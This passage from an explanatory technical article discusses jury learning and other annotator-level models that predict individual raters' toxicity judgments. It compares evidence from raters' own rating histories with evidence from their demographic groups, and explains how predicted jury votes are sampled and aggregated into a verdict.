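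They combine the cross network with a deep network of three ordinary layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and sets negative results to zero. Such layers can pick up irregular patterns that products miss, but Wang and colleagues report that a deep network without a cross network needs almost ten times as many parameters. A final layer reduces everything to one number, the predicted score.

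### Training, and why every comment is a cold start

A film service can usually predict whether a subscriber will like a film by looking at what thousands of others thought of it. When nobody has rated the film yet, engineers call the problem a cold start. Jury learning normally faces a cold start, because platforms need verdicts on comments that have just been posted. The model can use only the comment's wording and how each rater judged similarly worded comments.

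Recommender systems often learn a separate list of numbers for each film from its ratings, but this doesn't work for a comment that has no ratings. Gordon and colleagues therefore used a language model to produce the numbers from the comment's text, and trained it together with the recommender network. To test the combined model under realistic conditions, they kept all ratings of 5,000 test comments out of the training data.

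The training went as follows:

1. They adapted BERTweet to the subject by training it on the large toxicity dataset from Jigsaw.
2. They attached the rater embeddings, the group embeddings and the Deep & Cross Network, all with random starting values.
3. They trained everything together for two epochs. An epoch is one pass through all the training ratings.
4. They froze the language model, so that its weights no longer changed, and trained the other parts for eight more epochs.

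Training has two stages because language models of this type start to memorise their training examples after a few epochs, while the new parts start untrained and need more time. Both stages minimised the mean squared error, the average of (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)² over all the ratings. Over ten epochs, a person who rated twenty comments supplies at most 200 training examples. Training ran on a single graphics card.

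### One prediction, taken apart

After training, the model can fill in the entire table, and anyone can then split each predicted score into three parts:

ŷᵢⱼ = mᵢ + sⱼ + gᵢⱼ

The item average, mᵢ, is the mean prediction for comment i across all raters. Rater j's severity, sⱼ, is how far that rater's predictions lie above or below the item averages, on average across all comments. The interaction, gᵢⱼ, is the remaining part of rater j's prediction for comment i, specific to that rater and comment.

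Suppose one comment mocks churchgoers and another insults a football referee. Raters F and G are equally strict overall. These numbers are invented and use the scale from 0 to 4.

| Rater and comment | Item average | Severity | Interaction | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, churchgoers | 1.6 | +0.5 | +0.9 | 3.0 |
| G, churchgoers | 1.6 | +0.5 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| F, referee | 1.2 | +0.5 | −0.1 | 1.6 |
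| G, referee | 1.2 | +0.5 | +0.2 | 1.9 |

The network has no separate component for each of the three parts, but it is fairly clear where most of each one comes from. The item average comes from the text embedding, and the severity comes from the rater and group embeddings. The interaction comes from the cross and deep layers, because only those layers combine the text with information about the rater.

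A rater's severity is easy to learn. Gordon and colleagues note that adding a fixed offset for each rater to an ordinary toxicity score predicts individuals far better than the ordinary score alone. But a model that learned only severity would be of little use for choosing a jury, because any jury's average verdict would be mᵢ plus the average severity of its members, so every jury would rank the comments in the same order of toxicity. Replacing jurors would only move the cut-off, which a platform could do without modeling raters, for example by lowering the score at which it hides comments from 2 to 1.5. To predict when jurors will disagree about *which* comments are worse, the model must also get the interactions between raters and comments right.

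Interactions are hard to learn from twenty ratings. Suppose F's scores scatter around F's true tendency with a standard deviation of one point. The estimate of F's severity, averaged over twenty comments, then has a standard error of about 0.22 points. If only two of them were about religion, the estimate for that topic has a standard error of about 0.71 points, almost as big as the interaction itself.

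The standard statistical remedy is again partial pooling. In its simplest form, the estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = n/(n + k) × the rater's own average + k/(n + k) × the average of similar raters

Here n is the number of relevant ratings the person gave. The constant k is large if single ratings are noisy and small if people really differ a lot. Suppose F scored the two comments about religion 1.2 points higher than severity alone would predict, raters like F scored such comments 0.6 points higher, and k is 2. The two averages then count equally, so the estimate is 0.9, as in the table. With twenty comments about religion, F's own average would have a weight of 91%.

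Gordon and colleagues' network contains no such formula, but its limits have a roughly similar effect. It represents each person with 32 numbers, too few to store every peculiarity, and people with similar numbers get similar predictions. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that relying on other people's ratings in this way is risky as well as necessary. A model can rely on them too much, especially for people or groups with few ratings, and a juror's predicted vote then mostly reflects other people's opinions.

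### Adapters and clusters

Ignatev and colleagues give each rater a slightly different version of the encoder itself. Copying the whole encoder for every rater would be absurdly large, so they use adapters, which are small corrections to weights that otherwise stay frozen. If W is one of the encoder's weight matrices, the adapted version is

W′ = W + B × A

A and B are thin matrices, so the adapters in this study need 3,072 numbers for a 768-by-768 W, which itself has 589,824. Training a separate set for every rater would still require many numbers in total, so a second network, called a hypernetwork, generates them. It takes a rater's ID number and a layer number and outputs the A and B for that combination. Only the hypernetwork is trained.

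For a dataset with 819 raters, separate copies of the encoder need about 102 billion parameters, separate adapters need 540 million, and the hypernetwork needs 5.9 million. With only six raters, separate adapters need fewer parameters than the hypernetwork.

Ignatev and colleagues also argue that freezing the encoder prevents raters who give one text opposite labels from pulling the shared weights in opposite directions, as happens in ordinary training. It's unclear from their results whether this matters much. For the average rater, the hypernetwork did about as well as AART or a little better on two datasets, but clearly worse on a third, about irony. It is also around sixteen times slower to run than an ordinary classifier, and it needed careful tuning to avoid just learning the most common label.

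Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, go the other way and model fewer people. They put raters who agree with each other into clusters and give each cluster one output. For every pair of raters, they take the items that both have labeled and compute Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa (κ) compares the share of items on which two raters agree with the share on which they would agree by chance. Two raters who agree on 80% of items when chance would give 50% have a kappa of 0.6. The distance between them is 1 − κ, or 0.4. The standard clustering algorithm k-means then groups raters who are close together, and each cluster's label for an item is the majority vote of the members who labeled it. The method needs no demographic information.

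Belay and colleagues grouped the raters in each of 15 datasets into clusters. In 11 of the datasets, separate models for each cluster predicted the majority label better than separate models for each rater. In one of the 15, a set of Nigerian Pidgin tweets labeled for sentiment, they sorted eleven raters into three clusters. One of these raters had labeled 46% of the tweets and another 4%.

That comparison provides little evidence about juries, because a good match with the majority label doesn't show that a cluster's output resembles its members' views. Members of a cluster also all get the same predicted vote, so a jury of twelve drawn from three clusters has at most three different opinions. And the method depends on raters having items in common. Two people in the toxicity data rarely rated the same items, so nearly all of the 149 million pairs would have no kappa. The calculation would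 be easy in DICES-350, where everybody rated everything.

### Language models that read a rater's record

A large language model can read the rater's history as text instead of using embeddings. The prompt lists some comments the person has rated, with the scores, and then gives the new comment. The model's most probable continuation is the predicted score. Twenty short comments fit easily into one prompt. Developers can also fine-tune the model (continue its training) on many such records so that it gets better at using them. A simpler version, called persona prompting, describes the person in a sentence or two ("a conservative woman of 60") and asks for that person's answer.

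Xu and Jurgens are sceptical of the persona version. It usually simulates each person separately, so nothing learned about one rater helps with another. Its answers also change with the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. Persona descriptions explain only a small part of the variation between people, and they invite stereotypes. When researchers fine-tuned models with demographic details included, the models seemed to rely more on signals specific to each rater than on patterns shared by a group. This is a reason to give the model the person's actual ratings.

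Letting the model reason step by step before it answers has had mixed results. In some experiments, it brought predictions closer to the real pattern of disagreement. In others, long reasoning mainly helped the model decide on a final answer and did little to improve its predictions of what share of raters would choose each label. This may matter less when predicting one juror's vote than when predicting the whole crowd's ratings, but Xu and Jurgens regard the method as limited, and most of this work is very recent.

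### A rater the model has never seen

Jury learning draws its jurors from the rater pool, so the model has normally been trained on ratings from every juror. If a platform wants its own members on the jury, the model must predict the judgments of people whose ratings weren't in the training data.

| Method | What the model has on each known rater | What it needs for a new one |
|---|---|---|
| One head per rater | a set of 769 weights | ratings from the person, and a new head trained on them |
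| Jury learning | 32 numbers, plus those of the person's groups | ratings and some training; until then, only the groups' numbers |
| Hypernetwork | a short list tied to an identification number | ratings and some training, or a stand-in |
| Clusters | membership of one cluster | ratings of items that existing raters also judged |
| Language model with past ratings | the ratings themselves, in the prompt | a few ratings, and no training |

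Partially pooled models can work for new raters, as Xu and Jurgens say they do, only if they receive information about the rater besides an ID number. Ignatev and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not. They suggest giving the hypernetwork demographic details, or finding the known rater who most resembles the new one and using that rater's adapter. If the resemblance is only demographic, the new rater's predicted judgments on the jury would be those of one other person of the same age and gender.

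The test scores also don't show how well the model would predict new raters' judgments, because when all of a rater's ratings were in the test set, the researchers moved them into the training data before training began.

For designs with embeddings, a sensible way to add a new rater would be to freeze the rest of the model and fit only that rater's embedding. In jury learning, that means fitting 32 numbers from perhaps twenty ratings, which take the person about ten minutes to supply.

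## What the predictions rest on: a rater's own history or demographic group

An annotator-level model can use two kinds of information about a rater: the ratings that person has already given, and survey answers such as age, gender and race. Practitioners usually assign jury seats by survey answers. If group membership largely determined people's judgments, any conservative woman in a seat reserved for one would cast much the same vote. The less group membership matters, the more the vote depends on which conservative woman the system draws and how accurately the model predicts her ratings.

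### Jury learning on 5,000 new comments

Gordon and colleagues tested their model on the 5,000 comments held out of training, which had 24,545 ratings from 11,262 people. They measured accuracy by mean absolute error (MAE), the average absolute difference between predicted and actual scores on the 0-to-4 scale.

| What the model uses | MAE |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.90 |
| Text and the rater's groups | 0.81 |
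| Text, groups and the individual rater | 0.61 |

The text-only model is an ordinary classifier trained on aggregated labels, so it predicts the same rating of a comment for everyone. The group model is jury learning's network without the rater embeddings, so two people with identical survey answers get identical predictions. Adding group information lowers the error by 0.09, and adding the rater embeddings lowers it by another 0.20. The remaining error of 0.61 is still large for a single vote. For example, if a juror would rate a comment 2 and the platform hides comments rated 2 or higher, a prediction of 1.4 would wrongly count as a vote to keep the comment.

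The text-only model was also much worse for some raters than for others.

| Raters | Text-only model | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The baseline model's error was 35% larger for Black raters than for Asian raters, and jury learning cut that difference to about 5%. This is a strong result, because a platform that reserves seats for Black jurors needs their predicted votes to be about as accurate as everyone else's. The accompanying head counts contain a mistake, since the 6,077 men and 6,985 women add up to 13,062 people, more than the 11,262 in the whole test set.

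Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to compose juries, and the moderators chose far more non-white and non-binary jurors than a random draw from the rater pool would include. For the jurors they chose, the text-only model's MAE rose to 1.05, while jury learning's was 0.62.

### A baseline for strictness

The model was tested on new comments, but the people rating them had also rated comments in the training data. Fewer than 5% of all the comments went into the test, so someone who had rated twenty would typically have one rating in the test and nineteen in the training data. The 0.61 therefore measures the model's error for raters it was trained on, not for a platform's own members who have never rated anything.

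The test also has no baseline that only adds a fixed offset for each rater's severity to an ordinary classifier's score. As a rough estimate, if prediction errors follow a bell curve, jury learning's reduction in MAE from 0.90 to 0.61 corresponds to a reduction in average squared error from about 1.27 to 0.58, a difference of 0.69. A perfectly estimated offset for each rater would achieve the same reduction if the raters' severities had a standard deviation of 0.83 points. That is probably too wide a spread for a five-step scale, but even a standard deviation of 0.6 would account for about half of the gain.

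An unknown part of the improvement comes from learning which raters are strict overall, and the rest comes from learning what each rater is strict about.

Research on other kinds of labels suggests that raters differ in both respects. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) separates a rater's general response style (how readily they give a text several emotion labels) from which neighbouring emotions they merge or keep apart. One rater gave a core emotion to only 184 of 1,677 items and hardly ever added a second. An offset would describe most of what is unusual about that rater, but it would miss someone who labels as often as everyone else and draws the line between two emotions in a different place.

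### Adding groups to what a model knows about a person

Gordon and colleagues did not test their network with rater embeddings alone, so their results can't show whether adding demographic groups helps once the model has an embedding for each rater. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using a sample of 111,780 ratings from the same toxicity data, which 5,002 people gave to 22,360 comments.

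They started from the design with a shared text encoder and one head per rater. Between the encoder and the heads they inserted group layers, one for each group of a given attribute. A 30-year-old's prediction passes through the layer for ages 25 to 34 and then through that person's own head. If G is the matrix of weights in the layer for rater j's group, the prediction is

ŷᵢⱼ = wⱼ · (G hᵢ) + bⱼ

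Because both steps are linear, wⱼ and G combine into a single list of weights for rater j. The head could in principle have learned that list by itself, so the group layer doesn't let the model represent any new kind of opinion. It can help only by pooling data, since everyone in the group contributes to G. Each person gave only about 22 ratings, so pooling ought to be able to improve the predictions.

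A model can also do better just because it has more parameters, so Orlikowski and colleagues trained a third version in which they assigned raters to groups at random, keeping the group sizes the same. If the real groups carry information, the model that uses them should predict better than the one that uses random groups.

The researchers converted the scores to yes-or-no labels, counting 2 or more as toxic. They ran four-fold cross-validation three times, always testing on comments the model had not seen. The results below are macro F1, the average of the F1 for "toxic" and the F1 for "non-toxic". Raters in different groups mostly judged different comments, so the results are comparable only within a row.

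| Raters | Heads only | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Non-binary | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.39 | 60.44 | 60.52 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.72 | 66.63 | 66.92 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, either for these groups or for those based on education and sexual orientation. The random assignment had the highest average for most groups. The apparent gain for non-binary raters means little, because there were only 23 of them and their scores varied by six or seven points between runs.

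This result can be reconciled with jury learning's because the two experiments removed different information from the model. Gordon and colleagues removed the individual rater and kept the groups, and Orlikowski and colleagues did the reverse. Both results make sense if group membership improves predictions when a model has no other information about a rater, but adds almost nothing when it has twenty of the rater's own judgments. If so, the group embeddings may contribute very little to jury learning's 0.61.

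Even the group model's 0.09 gain over the text-only model may not come entirely from information about raters' gender or politics, because the text-only model learned from aggregated labels and the group model from individual ratings.

Jury learning could also do better because its network uses seven survey answers together, whereas each group-layer model used only one attribute. A single attribute is too coarse if, for example, gender affects ratings differently among graduates than among people who left school early. Jury learning also predicts scores, which preserve differences in strength that a yes-or-no label loses. Orlikowski and colleagues add that the toxicity data cover insults of every kind, and they expect groups to matter more where the content is about the groups themselves. Earlier research found, for example, that LGBTQ raters tend to judge homophobic text as more toxic than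 others do.

### A number in place of a description

Two years later, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) returned to the question in *Beyond Demographics*, using a large language model. Their five datasets held 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people and covered the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, sentiment, and the safety of the chatbot replies in DICES-350. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to predict one person's rating of a text, and this time they tested every combination of inputs. The line before the text was empty, described the rater's race, age, gender and education, gave an arbitrary number such as "unique identifier 72", or included both the description and the number.

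When the texts were new and the raters familiar, the description helped a little on all five tasks, and the number identifying the rater helped much more. Giving the model both was no better than giving it the number alone, so the number already supplied whatever the description contributed.

For new raters, neither the description nor the number improved predictions meaningfully over the text alone. A new rater's number carries no information. But if the model had learned how, say, older women tend to judge politeness, the description should have helped it predict the ratings of an older woman who was not in the training data.

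Orlikowski and colleagues then found that, among the familiar raters, the descriptions had improved predictions mainly for people whose combination of attributes was unique in the data. Suppose the pool contains a single Asian man in his sixties with a doctorate. The description "Asian, 60 to 64 years old, a man, a doctorate" then identifies him just as "unique identifier 72" would, and the model learns his individual habits as if they were those of his demographic group. If a second man with the same description later joins the pool, the model will predict the first man's opinions for him.

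Jury learning's group model may have benefited in the same way. Three genders, five races, eight levels of education, four political affiliations, six age bands, two answers on parenthood and four on religion give 23,040 possible combinations for 17,280 raters. Most raters would share a combination with someone else, because the common combinations contain many raters, but a member of a small group would often be the only rater with theirs. Part of the improvement from 0.90 to 0.81 may therefore come from information about individuals rather than groups. Settling this would require testing the group model on raters who were absent from the training data.

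Llama 3 is now an old model, and a stronger one might extract more from a description. But the researchers got nearly the same results with Mistral 7B, a similar-sized model from another company.

### From a group's average to one person

The title of the 2023 paper refers to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from the average of their group. Statisticians have known about it since at least 1950. In Orlikowski and colleagues' example, white raters are on average more likely to label African American English as toxic, but a particular white rater may not be.

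Predicting raters' judgments from their race can produce many errors even when the groups differ substantially. Suppose 60 of 100 white raters and 40 of 100 Black raters call a comment toxic. A model that assigns each rater the majority view of their race would be wrong about 80 of the 200 people, or 40%.

In real data the gaps can be narrower than that. For DIVE, the dataset of generated images, Rastogi and colleagues estimated the probability that a rater from one group gives a higher harm score than a rater from another, where 0.5 means no difference. It was 0.55 for women compared with men, 0.57 for Black compared with white raters, and 0.503 for Generation Z compared with Generation X. When raters estimated how harmful *others* would find an image, the figures for gender and race fell to 0.52 and 0.53.

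Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, measured how much of the variation between raters such groups explain. They used eight datasets of safety ratings, including DIVE and DICES-990. For each they fitted a multilevel regression, a model that estimates an effect for every rater and every item at once. For ratings on a numerical scale, in the notation used earlier, it is

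yᵢⱼ = β₀ + sⱼ + vᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here β₀ is the overall average, sⱼ is rater j's severity, vᵢ is how harmful item i seems to people in general, and εᵢⱼ is whatever remains. The researchers added the raters' age, gender and (where available) ethnicity to the equation and checked how much the variance of sⱼ shrank. If demographics explained severity completely, that variance would fall to zero.

Accounting for raters' demographics reduced the variance in their severity by 5.25% on average. Cultural zones, which group countries by their answers to the World Values Survey, reduced it by 5.08%. In DICES-990, demographics accounted for 7.4% of the variance and cultural zones for 7.6%. Most of these effects were statistically significant, so the groups do differ. But a 5% reduction in variance cuts the standard deviation by only 2.5%. If raters' severities have a standard deviation of 0.50 points, knowing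 their age, gender and ethnicity leaves an unexplained standard deviation of about 0.49.

The regression measures only overall strictness. A group that is stricter than others about attacks on itself and more relaxed about everything else would look average, so these percentages could understate how much group membership helps predict ratings on particular topics.

Even when a rater's group only weakly predicts their rating, two groups' majority votes can still differ. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another object to a reply. Guessing a person's rating from their group would be right only 55% of the time, yet the two majorities would be opposite. Saakyan and colleagues looked for such cases by sorting countries into four quadrants, according to whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression. They counted an item as culturally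 sensitive if exactly one quadrant's raters had a more than 50% chance of calling it unsafe by majority vote. In DICES-990, whose raters lived only in India and the United States, 130 of the 990 conversations were culturally sensitive. In 107 of those, the more traditional quadrant, presumably the Indian raters, objected. Across the datasets, raising the threshold from 50% to 70% reduces the share of sensitive items from roughly 10% to about 3%.

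Groups can differ in their average rating of a conversation even though knowing a rater's group does little to predict that rater's own rating. A jury with several seats for one group relies on that group's average, which is better supported by evidence than the prediction for any one seat.

### Language models that know a history, and those told a group

The 2025 competition on disagreement had a separate track for predicting individual raters' ratings, and eleven of the fifteen teams entered it. For the datasets with numerical scales, Leonardelli and colleagues divided the gap between the predicted and actual score by the range of the scale. By this measure, jury learning's error would be about 15%, compared with 22.5% for its text-only baseline.

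Several teams relied on raters' past labels. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025) put ten of a rater's earlier judgments into a language model's prompt and asked it for the next one. They report that this predicts individual raters effectively. Sorensen and Choi built their system, Opt-ICL, by training a model on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement and then fine-tuning it for each task. The prompt included the rater's demographics and as many of the rater's earlier labels as possible.

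A team from McMaster University relied on demographics and found that nationality and ethnicity helped the most. This is some evidence for using group information, though the team also warned that such features have limits. The contest results don't establish whether demographics or a rater's own history works better, because the systems differed in too many other ways.

Persona prompting tells a language model only the rater's demographic group. Rastogi and colleagues tried this on DIVE with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, which saw each image with its prompt and rated it as, for example, an Asian woman of Generation X. They compared the model's scores with those of real raters using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that both put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation averaged 0.024 without demographic details and was 0.23 with them. Ignoring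 ties, the share of pairs that the model ordered as the raters did rose from 51% to about 61%.

Rastogi and colleagues call the improvement small and inconsistent, and adding example ratings to the prompt left the average unchanged. It's odd that the correlation without demographics was so close to zero, because human raters agree to some extent about which images are worse. A model that could interpret the images should have matched them a little even without being told whom to imitate. The demographic prompt may have helped the model use the scale sensibly without making it any better at predicting Asian women's ratings in particular. A better test would be whether the model matches a group more closely when playing that group than when playing another. With demographics in the prompt, the results by ethnicity lie between 0.217 and 0.247, which doesn't suggest that the model captures any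 group's ratings closely.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested 45 language models on predicting human answers in 20 datasets, among them DICES-990. The models did not predict single raters. They estimated what share of people would choose each answer, and scored 0 if they did no better than spreading the shares evenly and 100 if they matched the real shares exactly. Take a conversation that 60% of raters call safe and 30% unsafe, with 10% unsure. An even spread puts about 27% of the raters in the wrong place. A prediction of 50%, 40% and 10% misplaces 10%, so it closes 62.5% of the gap and scores 62.5. (The benchmark divides by an average gap for the dataset, to avoid dividing by zero.)

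The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8 over the benchmark, and ten models scored below zero. For DICES-990, the models had to predict the ratings of the whole rater pool, with no group named. Hu and colleagues tested predictions for specific groups only on five large opinion surveys, where they deliberately chose questions on which groups differ. They broke down the results for five leading models, and all five predicted particular groups less well than the general population. The score fell by 1.2 points when groups were defined by gender, 5.0 when defined by political affiliation or ideology, and 9.9 when defined by how religious people are.

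Much stronger models have appeared since, and Hu and colleagues found that scores rise with model size, so 40.8 is not an upper limit. More recent results are not encouraging, though they come from small models. Saakyan and colleagues asked four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to predict whether each cultural quadrant would call an item unsafe. On DICES-990 and one other dataset, the models beat a rule that always answers "unsafe", but they did not beat it consistently on the only dataset with raters from all four quadrants. Saakyan and colleagues advise against replacing human raters with these models.

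### Raters who contradict themselves

A rater's consistency limits how well any model can predict their answers. Xu and Jurgens report that Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, found that raters answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

By the formula used earlier for the Jigsaw comments, a self-contradiction rate of 25% on yes-or-no questions means that about 15% of answers are slips. The best possible model would still get about 15% of the recorded answers wrong, even if it predicted every rater's settled opinion correctly. A model that repeated the rater's previous answer to the same question would get 25% wrong, because either answer can be a slip.

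Raters' inconsistency also limits how accurately a model can predict their scores. If a person's second score for a comment differed from the first by half a point on average, and these random variations were normally distributed, no model could reach an MAE below about 0.35. Nobody has published how much repeat scores differ in the toxicity data, so it is unclear how far better modeling could reduce jury learning's MAE of 0.61.

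People agree with themselves more than with each other. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five raters judged 60 images a second time. Their new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.79 on average, compared with 0.67 between different raters. At best, a model of individual raters could learn the difference between these figures, which is a rough estimate because it comes from only five people.

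### What fills a demographic seat

When a practitioner reserves six jury seats for women, jury learning draws six women from the rater pool and predicts each one's vote mainly from her own past ratings. If each juror has rated enough items, this avoids the ecological fallacy of inferring an individual's judgment from her group's. The six votes can differ a great deal depending on which women are drawn, because demographics explain only 5% of the variation in raters' strictness.

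The protection is weaker for jurors with few ratings, because their predictions rely more on survey answers. The best available evidence on such predictions is an MAE of 0.81 for familiar raters and, in *Beyond Demographics*, no gain for new ones. A language model told to play "a conservative woman of 60" has no rating history to use, so its vote is an estimate of a group's opinion presented as one person's.

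A practitioner who wants jurors with a certain outlook may do better to choose them for it directly than by demographic group. Xu and Jurgens cite research finding that raters' moral values influenced their judgments of offensiveness more than their geographic or cultural background did. A forum for religious discussion could look for raters whose past scores show that they take mockery of religion seriously, whatever their age or race. For most raters in the toxicity data, though, those scores would cover only one or two comments.

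## Composing a jury and counting its predicted votes

In jury learning, the user composes a jury by describing who may sit in each seat. The default is twelve seats because American courts use twelve jurors, but Gordon and colleagues allow any number that the rater pool can fill. In their web interface, the user attaches a "juror sheet" to each of twelve empty slots. A sheet can specify one trait (a Black juror), several traits (a Black LGBTQ+ woman), or a particular rater.

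Juror sheets describe each seat separately, so the user has to choose how race and gender combine. Totals alone would leave this open. If a user asked only for six women and six men, with three jurors from each of four racial groups, the three Black jurors could all be women or all be men.

Users of the interface cannot give a group more seats than it has annotators. In the study with community moderators, an average of 4% of the sheets specified more jurors than the pool contained, so Gordon and colleagues dropped them.

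### From twelve predictions to one verdict

When a new comment arrives, the model predicts a score for every rater in the pool. The rest is sampling and arithmetic, so a hundred juries cost hardly more than one:

1. For each seat, the system picks at random a rater who matches the sheet. Nobody sits twice on the same jury.
2. It averages the twelve predicted scores.
3. It repeats both steps until it has 100 juries. The same rater can sit on several of them.
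4. It takes the median of the 100 averages and compares it with the cut-off. This is the verdict.
5. It reports what share of the juries fell on each side of the cut-off.

Suppose the jury has six conservative and six liberal seats. One draw might give these scores, which are invented.

| Seats | Predicted scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Six conservatives | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Six liberals | 0.8, 0.9, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2 | 8.7 |

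The jury's average is 12.6 / 12 = 1.05. Suppose four more randomly drawn juries have averages of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. The median of the five averages is then 1.05. Gordon and colleagues set the cut-off at 1, which means "slightly toxic" on the rating scale. The median is above the cut-off, as are three of the five averages, so the verdict is "toxic".

The system can also return its result to another program, and the paper's sample output contains two percentages that are easy to confuse. On the jury it returns, 67% of the jurors (8 of 12) vote "toxic", while 85% of all the sampled juries reach that verdict. These figures are consistent, because if every juror had a two-in-three chance of voting "toxic", about 82% of juries would have at least seven such votes. A majority vote amplifies a lead, so the share of juries that reach a verdict is usually further from 50% than the share of jurors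 who vote for it. A platform that told a user "85% of juries found your comment toxic" would be accurate, but the user would probably imagine more agreement than there is.

A moderator can also open a single jury and inspect its members. For each juror, the interface shows the predicted score, where it falls among the predictions for the rest of the juror's group, the comments that person actually rated, and the model's average error for that person.

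### The weight behind a seat

A number of seats translates into a weight for every rater. Suppose group k holds nₖ of the n seats and has Nₖ raters in the pool. Each of those raters has a chance of nₖ/Nₖ of sitting on any given jury, and a juror's score makes up 1/n of the jury's average. The rater's expected weight is the product:

weight = (nₖ / Nₖ) × (1/n) = nₖ / (n · Nₖ)

The Nₖ members of a group have a combined weight of nₖ/n, so the weights of all raters add up to 1. Someone can match more than one kind of sheet, such as a conservative woman when the jury has seats for women and seats for conservatives. Her total weight is then roughly the sum of her weights from the two.

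About 2,765 of the 17,280 toxicity raters (16%) are LGBTQ+. If they get six of a jury's twelve seats and the other 14,515 raters get the rest, each LGBTQ+ rater has a weight of 6 / (12 × 2,765), or about 18 in 100,000. Each of the others has about 3.4 in 100,000, so an LGBTQ+ rater's opinion counts about five times as much. In a plain average of the whole pool, every rater would have a weight of about 5.8 in 100,000.

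The weights can become far more uneven for narrow groups. Gordon and colleagues' test set included 54 Hispanic conservative men. If a group that size held one seat, each member would have a weight of 154 in 100,000, almost 27 times the weight in a plain average.

As the number of juries grows, the average of their scores approaches

Σₖ (nₖ/n) × qₖ

where qₖ is the average predicted score of everyone in group k. Suppose the model predicts an average of 1.4 for LGBTQ+ raters and 0.8 for the others. The jury with six seats for each then averages 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.1, which is "toxic". The whole pool, weighted equally, averages 0.90, which is "not toxic". Nobody has to draw a jury to find this out. The long-run average is a weighted mean of the predictions, and a spreadsheet could compute it exactly.

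### What the hundred draws add

Taking the median of the juries' averages can give a different answer from the weighted mean. Statisticians call this procedure the median of means. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) defines its standard form, which divides the data into groups of roughly equal size, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages. An outlier can distort only the average of the group that contains it.

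Juries overlap, which the standard form does not allow. Laforgue, Clémençon and Bertail (2019), in *On Medians of (Randomized) Pairwise Means*, analysed a version in which every group is a fresh random draw from the same data. They found that this version keeps the main advantages of the original and allows any number of groups, even more than there are data points. This matters when a group of raters is small. For example, 54 people filling six seats on each jury can supply only nine juries without anyone serving twice, but they can supply a hundred overlapping ones.

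The median can change the verdict, for example when the model predicts 4 for one person in a group of ten raters who share one seat, and 0.98 for everyone else.

- The weighted mean is 0.98 + (1/10) × (3.02/12) = 1.005, so the comment is just "toxic".
- The person sits on about one jury in ten. Nine in ten juries average 0.98, so the median is 0.98 and the comment is "not toxic".

Ignoring the 4 is right if it is a modeling error, but if that person really would find the comment extremely toxic, the median discards the only strong objection in the pool. Gordon and colleagues value the median's resistance to modeling errors and acknowledge the risk of losing real objections, which can make a divided group look uniform.

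Both effects are probably small in practice. Statisticians developed the median of means for data with occasional huge values, but toxicity scores run from 0 to 4, so one juror in twelve can move a jury's average by at most a third of a point. Gordon and colleagues also note that the median does not help when the model makes the same mistake about most of the jurors.

The share of juries on each side is more useful because it measures how much the verdict depends on which members of each group get the seats. But it also depends on the number of seats. Suppose predicted scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.7 and the expected average is 1.1. Averages of twelve-person juries then have a standard deviation of about 0.20, and about 69% of the juries reach a "toxic" verdict. With 120 seats in the same proportions, and the same raters, predictions and weights, the standard deviation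 falls to 0.064 and 94% reach that verdict. A platform that reports the share should therefore also report the jury size, and compare shares only between juries of equal size.

Drawing more juries makes the 69% estimate more precise, whereas adding seats can change the percentage itself. The standard error is about five percentage points with 100 juries and would be about half a point with ten thousand. *On Finite-sample Concentration of Median of Incomplete U-Statistics* (2026) similarly concludes that, for a related estimator that averages over pairs of data points, extra blocks make the median more certain but don't change the error inside each block.

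Small groups distort the share in a way that could mislead a moderator. If a group has exactly six raters and holds six seats, the same six people sit on all 100 juries. Because those seats draw on so few people, they add no variation between juries, and the verdict looks steadier.

### Averaging scores or counting votes

Gordon and colleagues average the jurors' scores if the task calls for a number and count votes if it calls for a label. For the jury of conservatives and liberals in the table, this choice changes the verdict. The average is 1.05, so the comment is "toxic", but only five of the twelve jurors have a predicted score of 1 or more, so a vote goes seven to five for "not toxic". High predicted scores from some of the liberals raise the average, whereas in a vote the juror at 2.2 counts as much as the juror at 1.1.

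*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), a paper on how AI systems could serve people with differing values, gives a general description that covers both voting and averaging. Each juror is a function that assigns a number to an item, and a "welfare function" combines the numbers into one. Voting replaces each number with 0 or 1 before adding them up. The paper warns that majority rules invite a tyranny of the majority and that averages give too much influence to fanatics, since a juror who gives every comment a 4 moves the average more than a moderate one does. Averaging also assumes that one person's 2 means the same as another's. Voting makes the weaker assumption that jurors agree on what a rating of 1 means.

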